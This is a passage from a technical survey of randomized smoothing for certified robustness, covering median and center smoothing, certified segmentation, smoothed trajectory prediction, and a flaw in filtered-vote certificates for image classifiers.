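l + (u − l)Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − l)/(u − l)) ± r/σ).

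This interval widens with the range u − l, even if nearly all the outputs agree. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, therefore replaced the mean by the median, or more generally by a quantile. The q-quantile is the value that a share q of the outputs don't exceed, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. They proved that after a shift of length r, the q-quantile lies between the quantiles at x for the shares

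Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ).

To see why, let t be the upper of these two quantiles. At x, the share of noisy copies with outputs no greater than t is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). By the half-space argument, this share is still at least q after a shift of length r, so the new q-quantile can't exceed t. The lower limit follows in the same way.

For example, let σ = 0.5. On 90% of the noisy copies, the estimated distance is spread evenly between 19 and 21 metres, and on the other 10% it is 100 metres. The median is 20.1 metres. For r = 0.25, the two shares are 31% and 69%, so no shift of that length can move the median outside the interval from 19.7 to 20.5 metres. The outliers pull the mean up to 28 metres but hardly affect the median. If outputs can range from 0 to 200 metres, the mean is guaranteed only to stay between 11 and 56 metres under the same shift. However, once r exceeds 0.64,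 the distance at which a 90% majority could lose a vote, the upper share passes 90% and the median's upper limit jumps to 100 metres.

In practice, the method sorts the sampled outputs and uses the binomial distribution, as the Clopper–Pearson bound does, to choose ranks that are safe limits. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and r = 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. With 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence, the upper limit is roughly the 1,900th smallest output instead of the 1,850th.

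They applied this to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. A box is four numbers, and they treated the label as a fifth, which is certified only if its lower and upper limits are equal. The harder problem was that a detector returns a list of varying length in no particular order, so the third box on one noisy copy may show a different object from the third box on the next. They grouped boxes by label and by position in the image, then sorted each group by location before taking medians.

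Chiang and colleagues obtained a weak certificate. They measured average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. On a standard collection of photographs, the detector YOLOv3 scored 48.7%. Smoothing reduced this to 32.0%, and the certificate guaranteed only 4.2%. An attack lowered the share of objects found by only 1.1%, which Chiang and colleagues take as a sign that the certificate is loose. That seems likely, but the attack used only five noisy copies to estimate each gradient, and attacks on smoothed classifiers grow stronger with more copies.

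### Smoothed trajectory prediction

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, smoothed with the mean and gave no certificate. Their models predict where another vehicle will go from its recent path. To cause a wrong prediction, an attacker drives that vehicle slightly differently, within what a real car can do. The defence averages the predictions for 20 noisy versions of the path. It adds the noise either to the recorded positions or to control inputs such as acceleration, from which a model of the car's motion reconstructs a path. Adding noise to the controls should produce fewer paths with impossibly sharp turns.

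The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, first without smoothing and then with it. The smoothing uses the mildest noise, 0.25 metres, and no retraining. Trajectron++ and ADAPT are the prediction models, L-GAP comes from a driving simulator, and rounD contains recordings of German roundabouts.

| Model, data and noise | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
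|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP, positions | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.66, 0.64 | 2.06, 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, rounD, positions | 0.12, 0.34 | 4.99, 1.41 | 6.34, 2.71 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP, controls | 1.17, 1.16 | 1.87, 1.51 | 2.95, 1.43 |
| ADAPT, rounD, controls | 0.54, 0.49 | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.75, 0.57 |

The paper concludes that smoothing reduces accuracy on ordinary data marginally at most. That fits three of the rows, but in the second row the error without an attack nearly triples. Training Trajectron++ on noisy paths reduced its error on rounD under the 0.25-metre attack to 0.49 metres, but its error without an attack was then 0.38. No smoothed version had an error without an attack below 0.30, more than twice the original 0.12. The type of noise also matters. With noise on the positions instead of the controls, ADAPT's error on rounD without an attack rose from 0.54 to 1.50 metres.

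The results under attack are probably too favourable. In the third row, the smoothed model has a smaller error under the 1-metre attack than under the 0.25-metre attack. An attacker who can change the path by up to 1 metre could also make the smaller change, so the 1-metre attack evidently didn't find the worst case. Schumann and colleagues leave certified guarantees to future work.

### Why a whole segmentation rarely has a majority

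A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. If each complete segmentation counts as one class in the vote, a large majority is hard to get because the noisy copies must agree on every pixel. A 1,024 × 2,048 image has about 2.1 million pixels. If each pixel independently got its usual label on 99.99% of the copies, all the usual labels would appear together with a probability of about 10⁻⁹¹. Errors in real segmentations aren't independent, but a single pixel that wavers between two classes is enough to prevent a large majority. Sentences have the same problem. If each word of a 20-word caption is independently stable on 95% of the copies, the whole caption appears on only 36% of them.

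Certifying every pixel separately brings two other difficulties. The radius for the whole image would be the smallest radius of any pixel, so one unstable pixel could reduce it to zero. And with a failure probability of 0.001 per pixel, the average number of false certificates per image could be as high as about 2,100.

### Certifying pixels one at a time

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) handles the unstable pixels by fixing a threshold τ in advance and abstaining on every pixel whose leading class has a vote share of τ or less. The remaining pixels all have the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. The paper's procedure, SegCertify, guesses each pixel's leading class from ten noisy copies of the image and counts that class's votes on a fresh batch. It then calculates a p-value for each pixel, the probability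 of at least that many votes if the true share were only τ.

A small p-value is evidence that the true share exceeds τ. With N pixels, the Bonferroni correction accepts a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N. The Holm correction, from 1979, is less strict and has the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Neither correction assumes that the pixels are independent, so all of them can share the same noisy copies.

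With 2.1 million pixels, α = 0.001 and 100 copies, a pixel needs 98 votes to pass the test for τ = 0.75 under the Bonferroni correction. Under Holm's rule, 97 votes are enough once about 77% of the pixels have passed. Most of the gap between 75% and 98% comes from using so few copies. More copies would narrow it, but each one requires running a large network on a large image.

With probability at least 1 − α, the certificates for all the labels that SegCertify returns for an image hold at once. Fischer and colleagues state that the thresholded model returns the same labels on any altered image within the radius, but the half-space argument proves only that the model returns the same label or abstains at each of those pixels. A class's share of the votes can fall from just above 75% to just above 50% at the edge of the radius, where the model would abstain. No other class can have more than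 half of the votes there, so the model can't return a different label.

The table shows results for 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, with networks trained at σ = 0.25. Each entry gives the share of pixels with a correct certified label, followed by the share of pixels with an abstention.

| σ | Radius | Image at full size | Image shrunk to half size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 88%, 11% | 88%, 6% |
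| 0.33 | 0.22 | 78%, 20% | 87%, 8% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 34%, 40% | 86%, 10% |

Without smoothing, an ordinary network labelled 97% of the pixels correctly on full-size images, and the noise-trained one 91%. The smoothed model abstained mostly on pixels that the network would have got wrong or whose classes the evaluation ignores, so smoothing itself reduced accuracy only slightly. Shrinking the image before segmenting it averages out part of the noise, which explains why σ = 0.5 does so much less harm at the smaller size. On Pascal Context, a harder dataset with 59 classes, 55% of the pixels had a correct certified label at radius 0.17, compared with 77% accuracy for an ordinary network.

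A radius of 0.17 covers only very small changes to a picture this large. Within it, an attacker can change one colour value by 43 brightness levels, or every value by about a fiftieth of a level.

### Outputs with only a distance between them

Some outputs don't divide into parts that can be certified separately. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) requires only a distance between outputs that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For boxes, this could be 1 minus the intersection over union (the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover).

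The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs on noisy copies of the input. A ball is the set of all outputs within some distance of a centre. As with the median, a few outliers have little effect, because the ball doesn't have to contain them.

Let z be the smoothed output at x, and suppose that the ball of radius ρ around z contains more than half of the noisy outputs at every input within distance r of x. Then the smoothed output z′ at any such input is at most 2ρ away from z. The point z′ is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs at that input. This ball has radius at most ρ, because the ball around z also contains at least half of them. The two balls share at least one output, because one contains more than half of the outputs and the other at least half. That output is within ρ of both z and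 z′, so z and z′ are at most 2ρ apart.

Finding ρ requires only the noisy outputs at x. Each output is either within ρ of z or not, so if the share within ρ at x exceeds Φ(r/σ), more than half of the outputs will still be within ρ of z after a shift of length r. The required share is 84% for r = σ and 98% for r = 2σ.

The exact centre can be very hard to compute, so the practical version uses the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. Its ball is at most twice as large as necessary, and the bound on how far the smoothed output can move rises from 2ρ to 3ρ. The method also adds a safety margin of 5 percentage points to the required majority and an allowance for sampling error. For r = σ, the ball then has to contain at least 87% of the outputs at x. If a ball of radius ρ = 0.05 does, an attack of length σ moves the smoothed output by at most 0.15.

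Kumar and Goldstein tested a face detector with r = 2σ for values of r from 0.1 to 0.5. The median certified distance over 50 test images stayed below 0.2. This guarantees an overlap of at least 80% between the boxes for the clean and the attacked image, though the guarantee is weaker for some images. With 10,000 copies, r can't be much larger than 2σ. At r = 2σ, ρ already has to be at least as large as 99.95% of the measured distances, and at a slightly larger ratio of r to σ the required share would exceed 100%.

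Kumar and Goldstein present their method as an alternative for segmentation too, since it avoids millions of separate tests and leaves no pixels without a label. But it certifies only the overall overlap, whereas SegCertify shows exactly which pixels have a guarantee. If the guaranteed overlap is 80%, an attacker can still choose which part of the segmentation to change, and a pedestrian may occupy far less than a fifth of it.

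### Votes among the copies that pass a filter

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count the votes among the rest. If a filter discards nine copies out of ten and the network labels 90% of the others A, only 9% of all copies are both retained and labelled A. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that using A's 90% share of the retained copies in the usual radius formula can give a false certificate. The half-space argument applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as "retained and labelled A". A's share of the retained copies is that probability divided by the probability of being retained, and the probability of being retained also changes as the input moves.

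Their example has one input coordinate and σ = 1. The network is confident enough only below −1, where it returns class 0, and above 1, where it returns class 1. The filter discards everything in between. At the input −0.1, a noisy copy falls below −1 with probability 0.184 and above 1 with probability 0.136. Class 0 therefore has a retained share of

0.184/(0.184 + 0.136) = 0.576,

and the usual formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19. By symmetry, however, the two classes tie at the input 0, which is only 0.10 away. At 0.01 the filtered vote returns class 1, although this input lies well inside the supposedly safe interval.

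The error grows as the filter becomes stricter. If the network were confident only on inputs below −3 or above 3, an input 0.33 from the boundary would have a retained share of 90% and a claimed radius of 1.28. Khilji and colleagues prove that retained shares alone can't guarantee any positive radius for filters in general.

The repair is to count discarded copies in the total. Dividing by all copies instead of the retained ones doesn't change which class leads, so the filtered classifier stays the same. The full formula then uses 0.184 and 0.136 as p_A and p_B, and gives

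½(Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.10,

the exact distance to the boundary. The one-against-the-rest form would give nothing here, because 0.184 is below one half.

With finite samples, the procedure uses Clopper–Pearson bounds on these shares of all copies. It computes two upper bounds for the strongest rival and takes the smaller. One is the largest upper bound among the rivals. The other, which Sheikholeslami and colleagues had used in 2022, follows because no rival can have more than what is left after A's votes and the discarded copies. The repair needs no extra runs of the network.

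The usual formula remains valid with retained shares if the filter's retained region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In the example, the region consists of two separate pieces, and a small movement of the input transfers weight across the gap from one to the other. A convex region has no such gap, and Khilji and colleagues prove that the retained noise then obeys the same limits as ordinary Gaussian noise. The cube of valid images is convex, so a system could safely discard copies with values outside the range from 0 to 1, but at σ = 0.25 this would leave almost no noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image. A denoiser discards no copies, so it is not a filter in this sense.

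### Two tests on image classifiers

AuditVotes, a published smoothing method, includes an image classifier that discards noisy copies whose highest softmax score is 0.9 or less, then calculates the certified radius from each class's share of the remaining copies. Khilji and colleagues recalculated its certificates for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 2,021 newer images from CIFAR-10.1, using σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies per image. The table shows the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius above 0.5.

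| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retained shares, not a valid certificate | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Same filtered vote, discarded copies counted | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

A valid certificate can understate the true distance, so the gap between the first two rows doesn't mean that 28% of the CIFAR-10 images have false certificates. To find out whether any certificates were false, Khilji and colleagues attacked 128 CIFAR-10.1 images, selected without looking at the network's outputs. For 12 of them, they found an altered image inside the claimed radius with a different filtered label, and confirmed each change with 250,000 new noisy copies of both the original and the altered image. The attack may have missed other false certificates.

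In their second study, Khilji and colleagues show that a filter with gaps doesn't always require the use of smaller shares. Their filter retains a copy only if its position along one fixed direction lies in either of two narrow bands. Both bands lie within one σ of a central point, so wherever the input is, the retained noise varies no more than ordinary noise in any direction. They prove that under this condition the 2018 Rényi bound of Li and colleagues is valid with retained shares, even though the usual formula isn't.

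They chose the direction using CIFAR-10 training images, then tested the filter on 2,000 images from another collection, CIFAR-10.2, again with σ = 0.25. The Rényi bound correctly certified 892 images at radius 0.2 and 381 at radius 0.5. Counting discarded copies correctly certified 725 at radius 0.2 and none at 0.5. It could not have certified any image at 0.5, because fewer than half of the noisy copies pass this filter. Even if all the copies that pass got the same label, a sample of 100,000 noisy copies would certify a radius of at most about 0.44.

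Ordinary smoothing without a filter still did better, certifying 948 images at radius 0.2 and 529 at 0.5. It also did better when Khilji and colleagues limited it to the number of network runs the filtered version had used. Both studies used the same trained network at one noise level, so a network trained to work with a filter might give a different result.
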